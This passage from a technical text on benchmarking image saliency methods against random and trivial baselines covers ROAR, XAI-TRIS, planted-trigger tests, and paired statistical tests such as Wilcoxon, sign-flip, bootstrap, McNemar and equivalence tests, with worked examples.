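For an object that covers 18% of the image, the chance score is 0.18/1.82, or 0.099. The score has to be computed for each image and then averaged. If one object covers 1% of its image and another covers 35%, the average size is still 18%, but the average chance score is 0.109 instead of 0.099.

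The number of selected pixels matters too. If the random selection covers a share t of the image, the chance score becomes

ta / (t + a − ta),

which grows with t. Selecting the whole image gives an IoU of a, or 0.18 in the example. A map that marks everything thus scores nearly twice as high as a random selection of the right size, so a benchmark should either fix the number of selected pixels or include the all-marked map as a baseline.

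Deletion and insertion have no such formula, because the score of a random order depends on the classifier and the fill-in. So the experimenter has to score random maps under the same conditions as the methods.

### A separate baseline for each metric

No single map can serve as the baseline for all metrics. A blank map is perfectly stable under Max-Sensitivity, but noise can be very unstable or perfectly stable, depending on how it is generated. If the metric divides the size of the change by the size of the original map, noise that is redrawn for each input and averages zero scores about √2 (1.41). Redrawn noise between 0 and 1 scores about 0.71, because the two maps share the same positive average. Noise drawn once and reused scores zero. None of these scores measures whether a method found the pixels that mattered, so a stability score is useful only alongside a metric on which constant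 maps do badly.

A blank map causes a different problem on metrics that rank pixels, because all its pixels are tied. Software that breaks ties in reading order removes the image row by row from the top, so the removed pixels form a compact region, which is not a neutral choice. Breaking ties at random turns the blank map into pixel noise. On the energy-based Pointing Game, the score for a map of zeros is undefined because it requires dividing by the map's total, which is zero. A map of ones gets the same score as noise.

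#### Gaze prediction

In gaze prediction, a uniform map is easy to beat, so the centre bias is a more informative trivial baseline. In the four-pixel example from the section on fixation models, submitting the centre bias as the map gives an AUC of 0.69, the same as the model's, and an NSS of 0.66, against the model's 0.68. The model scores above chance (0.5 for AUC and 0 for NSS) on both metrics even though it has learned hardly anything about this image.

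Information gain avoids the problem by subtracting the centre bias's score, which leaves the model with only 0.035 bits. Shuffled AUC takes its comparison points from other images, so the centre bias scores about 0.5 on average. A similar test for classifiers scores each attribution map against the map that the same method produces for another image.

### ROAR: remove, retrain and compare with random removal

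In 2018, Hooker and colleagues compared saliency methods with random removal on a large scale, using their ROAR procedure (RemOve And Retrain). For each method, they replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in every training and test image with the average colour. They then trained five ResNet-50 networks from scratch on the altered images and averaged their test accuracy. If a method ranks pixels well, accuracy should fall quickly as more of them are replaced.

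They tested 18 versions of the methods on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes), with a random ranking and an edge detector as controls. The table gives some accuracies on Food-101, where networks trained on intact images reached 84.5%. The last column comes from a companion test that keeps only the top 10% of pixels, so higher accuracy is better there.

| Ranking | Top 10% removed | Top 50% removed | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
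|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.7 | 75.8 | 68.4 | 68.1 |
| Edge detector | 81.2 | 78.9 | 69.6 | 69.1 |
| Gradient | 83.8 | 83.1 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 84.0 | 83.8 | 80.9 | 82.4 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 80.1 | 77.3 | 75.7 | 77.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 84.0 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 79.3 | 64.8 | 8.3 | 73.1 |
| VarGrad | 79.6 | 67.4 | 15.7 | 74.2 |

SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients of 15 noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients. Both far outperformed the random ranking on all three datasets. Hooker and colleagues report that the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than random at every level of removal. In their own figures, however, Guided Backpropagation was slightly better than random with 10% of the pixels removed, both on Food-101 and on Birdsnap (58.5% against 60.1%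 on Birdsnap).

The last two columns may explain why a ranking based on the network's own gradients could be worse than random. Accuracy is 82.4% with only the top tenth of pixels under Integrated Gradients, 80.9% with only the bottom tenth (what remains after removing the top 90%), and 68% with a random tenth. Both ends of the ranking therefore contain more information about the class than random pixels do, as one would expect if the bottom end holds pixels with strongly negative scores, which matter to the network as much as the positive ones.

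Hooker and colleagues also tried squaring the scores before ranking, so that only their size counted. All three methods then did slightly better than random. The well-known result that common methods are no better than chance therefore holds for signed rankings but not for squared ones. Hooker and colleagues note that squaring does not explain the much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

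#### Does retraining test the data or the model?

*GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more an indicator of how well a method finds the dataset's key features than a measure of one particular model, because ROAR tests newly trained networks.

Suppose each image contains two patches that both reveal the class, and the original network uses only one of them. A correct map ranks that patch first. After ROAR removes it, the new network learns to use the other patch, and accuracy does not fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but answer that accuracy will drop sharply once all the redundant features are gone, which is why ROAR removes pixels at several levels. The drop would reveal the redundancy, but not which patch the original network used.

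Song and colleagues construct a case in which a saliency map that contains no information about the model gets a better ROAR score than one that does. An image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the class is the colour of the first. Suppose the original map marks the first pixel for some models and the second for others. When the second pixel is removed, a retrained network still has perfect accuracy. Removing the first always reduces accuracy to chance, so a rule that marks the first pixel for every model scores better.

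The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to defend retraining also illustrate the objection. Each example has 16 features, which all contain the same random noise at different strengths. Four also contain a weak signal that indicates the class. The worst possible ranking puts the other 12 features first. Without retraining, removing those 12 made accuracy fall quickly, which Hooker and colleagues count as a failure of the older approach. With retraining, accuracy held up until removal reached the four features with the signal.

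But the other 12 features were useful to the original model because they let it estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the four that matter. The drop without retraining probably reflects the model's real dependence on them. ROAR instead tests whether another model could perform well without them.

#### Masks that reveal the class

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that retraining can also penalise a good map because of the shape of the removed region. In their example, the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. A good method marks the object, and the experimenter paints it over. The retrained network then classifies every image correctly from the position of the painted area, so the method scores poorly.

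They express the effect in terms of mutual information, I, the amount that one variable reveals about another:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

Here x′ is the altered image, C is the class and M is the mask, the set of removed pixels. The left side limits the accuracy that a new network can reach. On the right, the first term is the class information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second term is the class information in the mask's shape. The third would cancel the second if the altered image did not reveal the mask. When all removed pixels have one reserved colour, the altered image shows exactly which pixels were removed, so the third term is zero.

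Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills in the removed pixels by noisy linear interpolation, which makes the mask hard to detect. It also skips retraining, which cuts computation by up to 99%. Information leaking from the mask may have contributed to the high accuracies in the last column of the Food-101 table, since the outline of the remaining pixels can help a new network classify the image.

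#### Blur improves the score

The rectangle experiment suggests that ROAR favours compact maps. Song and colleagues tested this by blurring maps slightly, either with a Gaussian filter or by replacing each score with the highest in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. These filters don't use the model or the image, so they can't add information about what the model did. The researchers applied them to nine kinds of map, including a random map and an edge detector, on three datasets at three levels of removal.

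The Gaussian filter improved the average ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons, and the other filter did so in 74. The counts for ROAD were 78 and 76, so hiding the mask did not remove the advantage of blur. The counts include improvements of any size, some of them small, and the 81 comparisons share datasets and maps.

Even without filtering, smoother maps did better. Song and colleagues measured each map's total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. In linear fits across methods, total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. They recommend reporting total variation alongside the ROAR score.

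Similar evidence comes from *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), which applied ROAR to CIFAR-10. With DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM and three other methods did much better. One of those three, InputIBA, did slightly worse than Grad-CAM but matched it when its maps were smoothed.

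ROAR therefore needs a baseline of random noise with the same spatial scale as the saliency maps being tested, in addition to the scattered random pixels that Hooker and colleagues used.

### XAI-TRIS: planted shapes and edge detectors

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, avoided retraining by planting the relevant pixels themselves. They made images of 64 by 64 pixels that contain tetrominoes, shapes of four blocks as in the game Tetris, and trained networks on four tasks:

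- telling a T in one corner from an L in the opposite corner
- the same task, with the shape multiplied into the background instead of added to it
- telling a T from an L when the shape has a random position and rotation
- deciding whether a T and an L, both present in every image, are both brighter or both darker than the background, or one of each.

The background was independent noise, smoothed noise or a grey ImageNet photograph. For each combination, Clark and colleagues adjusted the visibility of the shapes until the networks were at least 80% accurate. They then scored 16 saliency methods and four trivial baselines: the Sobel and Laplace edge-detection filters, uniform noise, and the image itself with negative values set to zero. One metric was the share of attribution that falls on the shapes, also known as the energy-based Pointing Game.

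The trivial baselines often matched the saliency methods and sometimes beat them. On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly every method in the task with random positions and in the task with both shapes. According to the paper's abstract, popular methods often fail to significantly outperform random baselines and edge detectors. The main text supports this with box plots but does not name a statistical test, so "significantly" is best read as informal.

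The Laplace filter has an unusual advantage on those backgrounds because it responds to abrupt changes in brightness. Noise smoothed over ten pixels has hardly any, while the shapes have fairly sharp outlines. Clark and colleagues warn that the shapes in the random-position task are more conspicuous than objects usually are in practice. If an edge detector beats a saliency method there, the result shows how easy the shapes are to see, but doesn't show that the saliency method is useless on a busy photograph.

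Scores from different tasks also have different chance levels. In the tasks with fixed positions, both shapes count as relevant, and they cover 12.5% of the image before smoothing widens them slightly. In the random-position task, the single, thinner shape covers 1.6%. A method's share of attribution may therefore be lower in that task because the target is smaller. In the fixed-position tasks, a map from another image would be nearly impossible to beat, because the relevant pixels are in the same place in every image.

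#### Pixels that help without carrying the signal

Clark and colleagues attribute much of the poor performance on smoothed backgrounds to suppressor variables, which carry no information about the class on their own but help to cancel noise in other variables. Suppose a classifier receives two numbers. The first is the class (+1 or −1) plus noise. The second is only noise, with the same variance as the noise in the first and a correlation of 0.8 with it. The best linear classifier subtracts 0.8 times the second number from the first, so the second number is a suppressor. Smoothing a background makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so pixels just outside a shape can help to cancel the noise inside it.

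XAI-TRIS counts any attribution to a suppressor as an error. Clark and colleagues defend this on the grounds that people who use these methods expect them to pick out features related to the class. A doctor who sees a highlighted region in a scan may well conclude that the disease is there. However, the classifier in the example does use the second number, and removing that number changes its output, so a method that gives it no importance would be wrong about the model. XAI-TRIS therefore measures whether a map highlights the features associated with the class, and a method that scores lower than an edge detector could still describe the classifier correctly.

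#### The 2026 whitening study

Suppressors depend on correlations between pixels, so Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing those correlations before training would improve the maps in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*. They applied five transformations to an 8 by 8 version of XAI-TRIS with smoothed backgrounds, trained new networks on the transformed images and scored 16 saliency methods.

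Three of the transformations raised the average scores nearly to the level seen on backgrounds of independent noise. All three remove the correlations while treating the pixels symmetrically. The gains varied considerably between saliency methods and network types. Two other transformations, Cholesky whitening and partial regression, helped less.

Clark and colleagues' theoretical analysis pointed the other way. They derived the best linear classifier for the two-feature example after each transformation. Only partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part that the others cannot predict, reduced the suppressor's weight to zero. They note that this result does not extend to data with more features.

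Whitening changes the classifier as well as its inputs, so these gains do not help explain an already trained network. The gains also need to be compared with the trivial baselines, because the study plots those four baselines only for images without whitening. Whitening subtracts what neighbouring pixels predict, roughly as a Laplace filter does, so it may make the shapes stand out in the images themselves. If the whitened image, used directly as a map, improved as much as the saliency methods did, the gain would not be evidence that those methods had become better at explaining the network.

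### Planted triggers and the blank map

In *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 so that a small patch in the image would change its answer. For example, a smiley face made it answer "bullfrog". Since the patch changes the answer, a saliency method should highlight it. Casper and colleagues tested 16 methods from Captum, a software library, on 100 images with patches of 64 by 64 pixels.

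The metric was the L1 distance, the average absolute difference between a saliency map, with values between −1 and 1, and a mask that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. Most methods beat an edge detector most of the time, but nearly all lost to a blank map almost every time. Only occlusion frequently beat the blank map.

This sounds damning, but a short calculation shows how high the bar was. Let the patch have m pixels, and consider a map with values between 0 and 1. If S_in is the map's total on the patch and S_out its total elsewhere, the summed distance is

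(m − S_in) + S_out.

For a blank map, both totals are zero and the distance is m. So a method beats the blank map only if S_in is larger than S_out, meaning more than half of its attribution must fall on the patch. The patch covers 8% of the image, so noise would put 8% there. A method that put 40% of its attribution on the patch would do five times as well as chance but still score worse than the blank map. Negative scores make the test even harder to pass.

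Casper and colleagues concede that a map can be informative without matching the patch exactly. They also argue that the blank map is a weak baseline, because highlighting a single pixel on the patch would beat it. That is true only if the rest of the map is exactly zero. In practice, gradient methods spread small scores over the whole image, and these add up. A map that scores 1 on every pixel of the patch and 0.1 everywhere else ranks the pixels perfectly but still does worse than the blank map.

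Of the four triggers, one worked only on images of wallets and another only on images of red wolves. For these two, the network had to detect the object as well as the patch, so a correct saliency map should assign some importance to the object.

The comparison with the edge detector has the opposite weakness. An edge detector produces high values all over a detailed photograph, which gives it a large L1 distance, so a method could beat it just by having lower scores. In a later version of the paper, retitled *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues replaced the L1 distance with the Pearson correlation between map and mask. The correlation does not depend on the overall size of the scores, and it is undefined for a blank map.

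With this metric, on a ResNet-50 and a VGG19, only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. The gradient, LIME and three other methods that alter the input were only modestly better than it on average. The methods' loss to the blank map therefore reflects the L1 distance more than the methods themselves, but the correlation results are evidence that most of them were poor at finding these triggers. Casper and colleagues caution that occlusion's success may not extend to other kinds of fault. Occlusion is known to struggle with very small or very large features and with combinations of features.

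### Which wins over random hold up?

How convincing a win is depends on the baseline and on whether the metric favours the method's kind of map. In the study of sign-language recognition, Grad-CAM beat a random order on both insertion and deletion. The deletion result is stronger because scattered removal gives the random order an advantage on that metric. Grad-CAM's compact maps may partly explain the insertion result.

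Grad-CAM scores 0.56 on the energy-based Pointing Game with ViT-B/16, about three times chance. Smoothness alone cannot explain this score, because smoothing random noise does not raise the share of it expected to fall on the object. Part of the score could come from a preference for the middle of the image. Scoring a central blob or a map from another image would show how much.

Occlusion did well on Casper and colleagues' triggers and was nearly perfect on DiFull, where Rao and colleagues disconnected parts of the image from the output. In both cases, the experimenters knew which pixels could have mattered, and a smooth map alone was not enough to do well. Occlusion therefore has the most convincing record against trivial baselines here, at least for features roughly the size of the patch it slides over the image.

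SmoothGrad-Squared's success on ROAR is harder to judge because removing its top-ranked pixels tends to remove whole objects, and compact removals lower accuracy after retraining more than scattered ones do. On Birdsnap, removing the top 10% of pixels ranked by its Guided Backpropagation version left accuracy at 38.8%, 21 points lower than removing random pixels did. On CUB-200, removing a random rectangle of the same size lowered accuracy by only 10 points more than removing random pixels. The comparison is rough because the datasets and training differed, but it suggests that compactness accounts for only part of SmoothGrad-Squared's advantage over random pixels.

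## Testing one method against the baseline

Once an experimenter has chosen a metric and a baseline, each image has two scores, one for the method's map and one for the random map. The table below shows invented deletion scores for eight images. Lower deletion scores are better, so the difference is the random map's score minus the method's, and a positive difference means the method did better.

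| Image | Method | Random map | Difference | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.39 | +0.08 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.27 | +0.05 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.51 | +0.11 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.76 | +0.03 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.32 | +0.14 | 8 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.54 | −0.01 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.18 | +0.06 | 5 |

### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the last column, which ranks the differences by absolute size. The ranks of the six wins add up to 33, and those of the two losses to 3.

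If the method's maps were no different from random maps, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Eight images would then have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns of wins and losses. The ranks of the losses add up to 3 or less in five of these patterns: no losses; one loss, at rank 1, 2 or 3; or two losses, at ranks 1 and 2. The p-value is 5/256, or about 0.02.

This p-value is one-sided because it counts only results that favour the method. A two-sided test also counts equally lopsided results in favour of the random map, which doubles the p-value to 0.04. The two-sided test is safer, since some methods do worse than random. At a two-sided threshold of 0.01, a method tested on eight images would have to win on all eight to be significantly better than random (2/256, or 0.008), and with seven images no result could be significant.

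For larger samples, software uses a normal approximation instead of counting. Under the null hypothesis, the rank sum of the wins over n images has a mean of n(n + 1)/4 and a variance of n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24. With 256 images, the ranks add up to 32,896, and a method passes the 0.01 threshold if its wins account for just over 59% of that total.

The average difference in the example is 0.055, and the standard deviation of the differences is also about 0.055. Dividing the first by the second gives Cohen's d, an effect size, of about 1. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference is

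0.055 ± 2.36 × 0.055/√8, or about 0.009 to 0.101,

where 2.36 comes from the t-distribution for eight observations. The method also won on 75% of the images. So it probably beats the random map on this metric, but the average improvement could be as small as 0.01 or as large as 0.10.

### Choosing a paired test

| Test | What it compares | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | The average difference with zero | Many images, with no few extreme ones dominating |
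| Wilcoxon signed-rank | The ranks of wins and losses | A few extreme images should not decide the result |
| Sign-flip permutation | The average difference with zero | Few images, and the average is what matters |
| Paired bootstrap | Any summary of the scores | At least several dozen images, and an interval is needed |
| McNemar | Images where only one map scores a hit | Hit-or-miss metrics such as the Pointing Game |

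The sign-flip permutation test goes through the same 256 patterns of signs as the Wilcoxon test but averages the differences themselves instead of using their ranks. On the eight images above, it gives the same p-value. Suppose the method's score on image 7 were 0.94, so that it lost by 0.40 instead of 0.01. The average improvement would shrink to 0.006, and the one-sided p-value would be 0.125 with the Wilcoxon test but 0.48 with the sign-flip test. The Wilcoxon test uses only the rank of this loss, which is the largest difference, and ignores that it is nearly three times as large as the next. The sign-flip test is the better match for a benchmark that ranks methods by their average scores. With more than about 20 images, the experimenter can try 10,000 random patterns of signs instead of all possible patterns.

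For a paired bootstrap, the experimenter draws images from the sample with replacement until the new sample is the same size as the original, keeping each image's two scores together, and then computes the average difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages form a 95% confidence interval. The same procedure works for a median or any other summary whose confidence interval lacks a simple formula. It is unreliable for very small samples. With the eight images above, it would give an interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.09, which is too narrow.

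McNemar's test ignores the images where both maps hit or both miss. Suppose that on 1,000 images, both maps hit the object 390 times, only the method does so 250 times, only the random map does so 220 times, and both miss 140 times. The method scores 0.64 and the random map 0.61, the same as Integrated Gradients and the random map in the opening table. If the two were equally good, each of the 470 images with a single hit would be equally likely to go either way. The difference in standard errors is

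(250 − 220) / √(250 + 220) = 1.38,

for a two-sided p-value of 0.17. If there were only 60 and 30 such images, the scores could still be 0.64 and 0.61, but the p-value would be about 0.002. The two averages alone are therefore not enough for a paired test.

#### Two protocols from 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives new attribution methods by treating the backward pass through a network as a two-player game. The study tuned every adjustable method on 50 validation images, trying 2,021 settings across all methods, and scored the chosen settings once on 565 other images. The separation matters because the best of many settings tends to score too well on the images used to select it. The study used McNemar's test for the Pointing Game and a paired bootstrap for the other metrics.

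The paper's tests compare each method with the best method on that metric, not with a random map. On the Pointing Game for ViT-B/16, KernelSHAP scored highest at 0.961, and every other method in the main table was significantly worse. But KernelSHAP gives every pixel in a superpixel the same value, and the metric counted a hit if any pixel tied for the highest value lay on the object. A blank map would therefore score a perfect 1.0. When the researchers picked one of the tied pixels at random instead, KernelSHAP scored lower than one of their own methods.

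In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) introduced SEAMS, which searches for a small set of pixels that preserves the model's output. They compared it with other methods image by image. For each comparison, they checked whether the differences were normally distributed and whether the variances were equal, then used a paired t-test if both checks passed and a Wilcoxon test otherwise. They calculated confidence intervals from 10,000 bootstrap samples, correcting for bias and skew.

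The check for equal variances is unnecessary, because a paired t-test uses only the differences. Choosing the test based on the data also means that some comparisons concern averages and others ranks. One result from Trędowicz and colleagues shows why this matters. With only the 20% of pixels ranked highest by SEAMS, the DeiT-III-B/16 network gave the right class an average probability of 83.2%, compared with 79.0% for Integrated Gradients. The 95% intervals barely touch (81.2 to 84.8 and 76.5 to 81.2), which suggests a clear difference in averages, yet the paired test was not significant. This is probably because they used the Wilcoxon test here and much of the gap comes from a minority of images on which Integrated Gradients did very badly.

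With only the top 10% of pixels kept, SmoothGrad's average probability on ViT-B/16 was 14.3%. This evaluation did not include a random map either, so nobody can tell whether that score is better than chance.

### A benchmark that tests every method against random

Gevaert and colleagues did test each method against a random map. They ran 14 methods on eight datasets:

- MNIST and FashionMNIST, with greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels
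- CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with colour images of 32 by 32 pixels
- ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Places-365, with colour images of 224 by 224 pixels.

They used a small convolutional network for the first group, a ResNet-20 for the second and a ResNet-18 for the third. From each dataset they took 256 images that the network classified correctly. For each image, they drew one random map with values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and compared every method with it.

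The preprint uses a Wilcoxon test for each method and metric, with a significance threshold of 0.01, because the scores might not be normally distributed. For each significant result, it reports the median difference from the random map, rescaled so that the best method on each metric has a value of 1.

On the two greyscale datasets, most methods beat the random map on nearly all metrics. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the three datasets of large images, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did better on some metrics, while DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and Expected Gradients did better on others. Gevaert and colleagues suggest this is because Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP produce coarse maps, while the other three score single pixels. On SVHN, DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and Expected Gradients beat the random map on every metric.

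#### The share of images won

To compare two methods directly, Gevaert and colleagues measured the share of images on which one beat the other. They applied this to DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, a variant of DeepLIFT that takes much longer to run. The two had looked very similar in the tests against the random map, but on ImageNet, DeepSHAP won on 60% to 80% of the images for most metrics. The results were much closer on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST, DeepLIFT won on most images for almost every metric. DeepSHAP's extra computing time was therefore worthwhile on ImageNet but not on MNIST.

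They consider the share of images on which a method wins less useful when the baseline is a random map, because they expect any reasonable method to win nearly every time. But a method can beat the random map significantly and still lose to it on many images. If the differences are normally distributed with a Cohen's d of 0.16, the method wins on only 56% of the images, yet 256 images are enough for it to pass a t-test at the 0.01 level. Reporting the share would show how weak such a win is.

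The share of images on which a method beats the baseline does not measure the size of each win. A method that wins on 90% of images by 0.001 and loses on the rest by 0.5 is worse than the baseline on average. A paper therefore needs to report both the share of images won and the average difference.

#### Their guidelines

Most metrics ranked the methods inconsistently from image to image, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, so Gevaert and colleagues recommend statistical tests for any claim about a whole dataset. Their preprint sets out four steps:

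1. Choose a baseline, such as a random map or an edge detector.
2. Choose the metrics, either by hand or with a pilot study that keeps consistent metrics and drops those that duplicate one another.
3. Test every method against the baseline.
4. Compare a few of the best methods with each other, using paired tests and the share of images won.

In a pilot study of 64 ImageNet images, DeepSHAP and Grad-CAM did well against the random map. KernelSHAP and LIME did about as well but were much slower. In the direct comparison, Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most metrics, but DeepSHAP clearly won on one that deletes whole superpixels and one that counts how many pixels must be removed before the predicted class changes. The paper concludes that both maps may contain useful information, but that someone short of computing time might use only Grad-CAM.

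#### What changed in the journal version

In the version published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2024, Gevaert and colleagues replace the Wilcoxon test with a paired t-test and the median difference with Cohen's d. They also correct for testing several methods on each metric. The t-test is reasonable even if the individual differences aren't normally distributed, because the average of 256 differences is usually close to normal unless a few extreme images dominate.

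The journal's table lists 17 methods, including the newly added Grad-CAM++, ScoreCAM and XRAI, although the text still gives the number as 14. The split between coarse and fine-grained methods remains. A clearer weakness appears on FashionMNIST, where SmoothGrad, VarGrad, Guided Backpropagation and the Grad-CAM family do markedly worse than the other methods.

The guidelines now have six steps. The main addition is the model-randomisation test, and methods that fail this test are dropped before the full benchmark. XRAI passed on MNIST but failed on other datasets, so Gevaert and colleagues advise running the test on the dataset of interest. They also suggest trying an edge detector or an existing method as a stricter baseline, but leave this to future work.

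Both versions rescale the effect sizes so that the best method on each metric gets a 1. This makes methods easy to compare within a metric but hides how far any of them is from chance. Two methods with a Cohen's d of 0.2 and 0.1 would look the same as two with 2.0 and 1.0, so readers also need the unscaled values.

### One random map or many?

Using the same random map for all methods, as Gevaert and colleagues did, makes the comparison fair, because no method is tested against a weaker baseline than another. It also makes the tests dependent on each other. If the random maps happen to score badly on these 256 images, every method looks better than it should, and several may pass the test as a result.

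Suppose that a method's score on an image differs from the chance score by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that a single random map's score varies around the chance score by just as much. The difference between the two then has a variance of 0.05² + 0.05², and the average over 256 images has a standard error of

√(0.05² + 0.05²) / √256 = 0.0044.

Half of this variance comes from the random maps, which all the methods share. If the methods' own variations are uncorrelated, any two test results have a correlation of 0.5.

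Averaging the scores of ten random maps per image divides the random maps' part of the variance by ten. The standard error drops to 0.0033 and the correlation to 0.09. The experimenter would need about 465 images instead of 256 to get the same standard error with one random map per image. With 14 methods, the experimenter has to score 24 maps per image instead of 15, but the additional maps take almost no time to produce, and the random maps' scores can be reused for any method added later.

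The t-test and the bootstrap work as before with an averaged baseline. The exact versions of the Wilcoxon and sign-flip tests no longer quite apply, because they treat the two scores as interchangeable, and a useless method's score for one map varies more than an average over ten maps. The experimenter can instead run the whole benchmark with, say, 999 sets of random maps and count how many sets score at least as well on average as the method. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by 1,000. This tests the method against random maps on these images only, and does not account for how the result might differ on other images.

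For the Pointing Game, the average score of random maps can be calculated for each image from the size of the target area, without generating any maps. Subtracting this chance score from the method's hit or miss removes the variation that comes from drawing a random map. This is why Integrated Gradients' score of 0.64 was more than three standard errors above the expected 0.59, while the comparison with one invented set of random hits gave a p-value of 0.17.

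Some metrics add randomness of their own. Sensitivity-n and faithfulness correlation, for instance, both remove random sets of pixels. Gevaert and colleagues calculated sensitivity-n 100 times on each of 256 images and compared the variation between repeats with the variation between images. On large images, the repeats varied far less when the metric removed random sets of superpixels instead of single pixels. Where superpixels can't be used, averaging several runs also reduces the variation.

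### Images, networks and datasets

The unit of analysis, or what counts as one independent observation, has to match the claim. A test on thousands of images with one network can show that the method beats a random map on that network, but not that it would do so on another, even one with the same architecture retrained from a different random initialization.

Suppose a researcher trains five networks and tests a saliency method on 1,000 images with each. The method's average improvements over the random map are 0.06, 0.04, 0.05, −0.01 and 0.03, and the improvement varies across images with a standard deviation of 0.10.

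| What counts as one observation | Number | Average improvement | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An image | 5,000 | 0.034 | 0.0014 | 0.031 to 0.037 |
| A network | 5 | 0.034 | 0.012 | 0.0005 to 0.068 |

The narrow interval describes the average for these five networks. The wide one describes what to expect from other networks trained in the same way, including the possibility of almost no improvement. In general, the variance of the average over m networks with n images each is

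σ²_network/m + σ²_image/(mn),

where σ²_network is the variance of the true improvement between networks and σ²_image the variance between images. For simplicity, this assumes a separate set of images for each network. Adding images shrinks only the second term. With a single network, the first term stays as it is, and the data do not even show how large it is.

Gevaert and colleagues used one trained network per dataset, so each test covers only that network on that dataset. Their ImageNet results describe the ResNet-18 that comes with a common software library. The images, their size and the network all differ between the MNIST and ImageNet tests, so any of these could explain a difference in results. Gevaert and colleagues advise running a new benchmark for every use case, which is consistent with these limits.

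Images may not be independent either. *Playing the Network Backward* also tested its methods on 2,743 pairs of an image and an object class from Pascal VOC, where a photograph can contain several kinds of object. A photograph of a dog and a bicycle can contribute two pairs, and if the network handles that photograph oddly, both scores may be lower. A bootstrap should therefore draw whole photographs, with all their pairs. Several scans of one patient, or neighbouring frames of a video, should likewise be drawn together.

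To support a claim about networks in general, a researcher can calculate one average difference per network and apply a paired test to those averages. With five networks, a two-sided Wilcoxon test cannot give a p-value below 2/32, or about 0.06, even if the method outperforms the baseline on all five. With six networks, the minimum is about 0.03. Networks that share pretrained weights or training data may also behave similarly, in which case they provide less evidence than the same number of independent networks.

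### When the difference is not significant

A method that is better than random can still give a non-significant result if there are too few images or the metric cannot detect good maps. Gevaert and colleagues found an example of the second problem when they also tried their approach on tabular data. Two of their metrics count how many features the experimenter has to remove or restore before the predicted class changes. The p-values for these metrics were much higher on two datasets with only two classes than on datasets with more classes. Gevaert and colleagues suspect that removing features often left the prediction unchanged, which would give every method the same score.

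To show that a method is practically equal to random, an experimenter can use an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the experimenter must choose a margin, which is the largest difference too small to matter. The experimenter then runs two one-sided tests, one for whether the true difference is above the negative margin and one for whether it is below the positive margin. If both are significant at the 0.05 level, the experimenter can conclude that the method and the random map are equivalent within that margin. This gives the same result as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the negative and positive margins.

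Suppose the margin is 0.01, the average difference is 0.002 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05. With 256 images, the 90% interval runs from −0.003 to 0.007, so the method is equivalent to the random map within the margin. With 25 images, the interval runs from −0.015 to 0.019, which extends beyond the margin on both sides, so equivalence is not established. An ordinary t-test gives a p-value of about 0.5 with 256 images and 0.8 with 25, so the p-value is higher for the sample that provides weaker evidence of equality.

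| 90% interval for the improvement | Significantly better than random? | Equivalent within 0.01? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 to 0.040 | Yes | No | Better by more than the margin |
| 0.004 to 0.030 | Yes | No | Better, but perhaps by too little to matter |
| 0.002 to 0.006 | Yes | Yes | Better, but by too little to matter |
| −0.003 to 0.007 | No | Yes | Practically equal to random |
| −0.015 to 0.019 | No | No | Undecided |

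The column on significance refers to a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, which matches a 90% interval.

Choosing the margin is difficult because most metrics have no natural unit. One option is to set it as a fraction of the gap in score between the random map and a map known to be good. In the four-pixel model used earlier to explain deletion, that gap was 0.20, so a margin of one tenth would be 0.02. If no good map is known, the best score an optimised map can reach gives a rough upper limit on the gap.

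The same reasoning applies when researchers compare two attribution methods. The main table in *Playing the Network Backward* marks scores that are not significantly different from the best. On one metric, the share of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels that lie on the object, the best method scored 0.836 and KernelSHAP, which is marked, scored 0.823. If the two methods' scores were unrelated across images, their published intervals would imply a 95% interval for the difference of about −0.02 to 0.045, so a difference of four percentage points is still possible.

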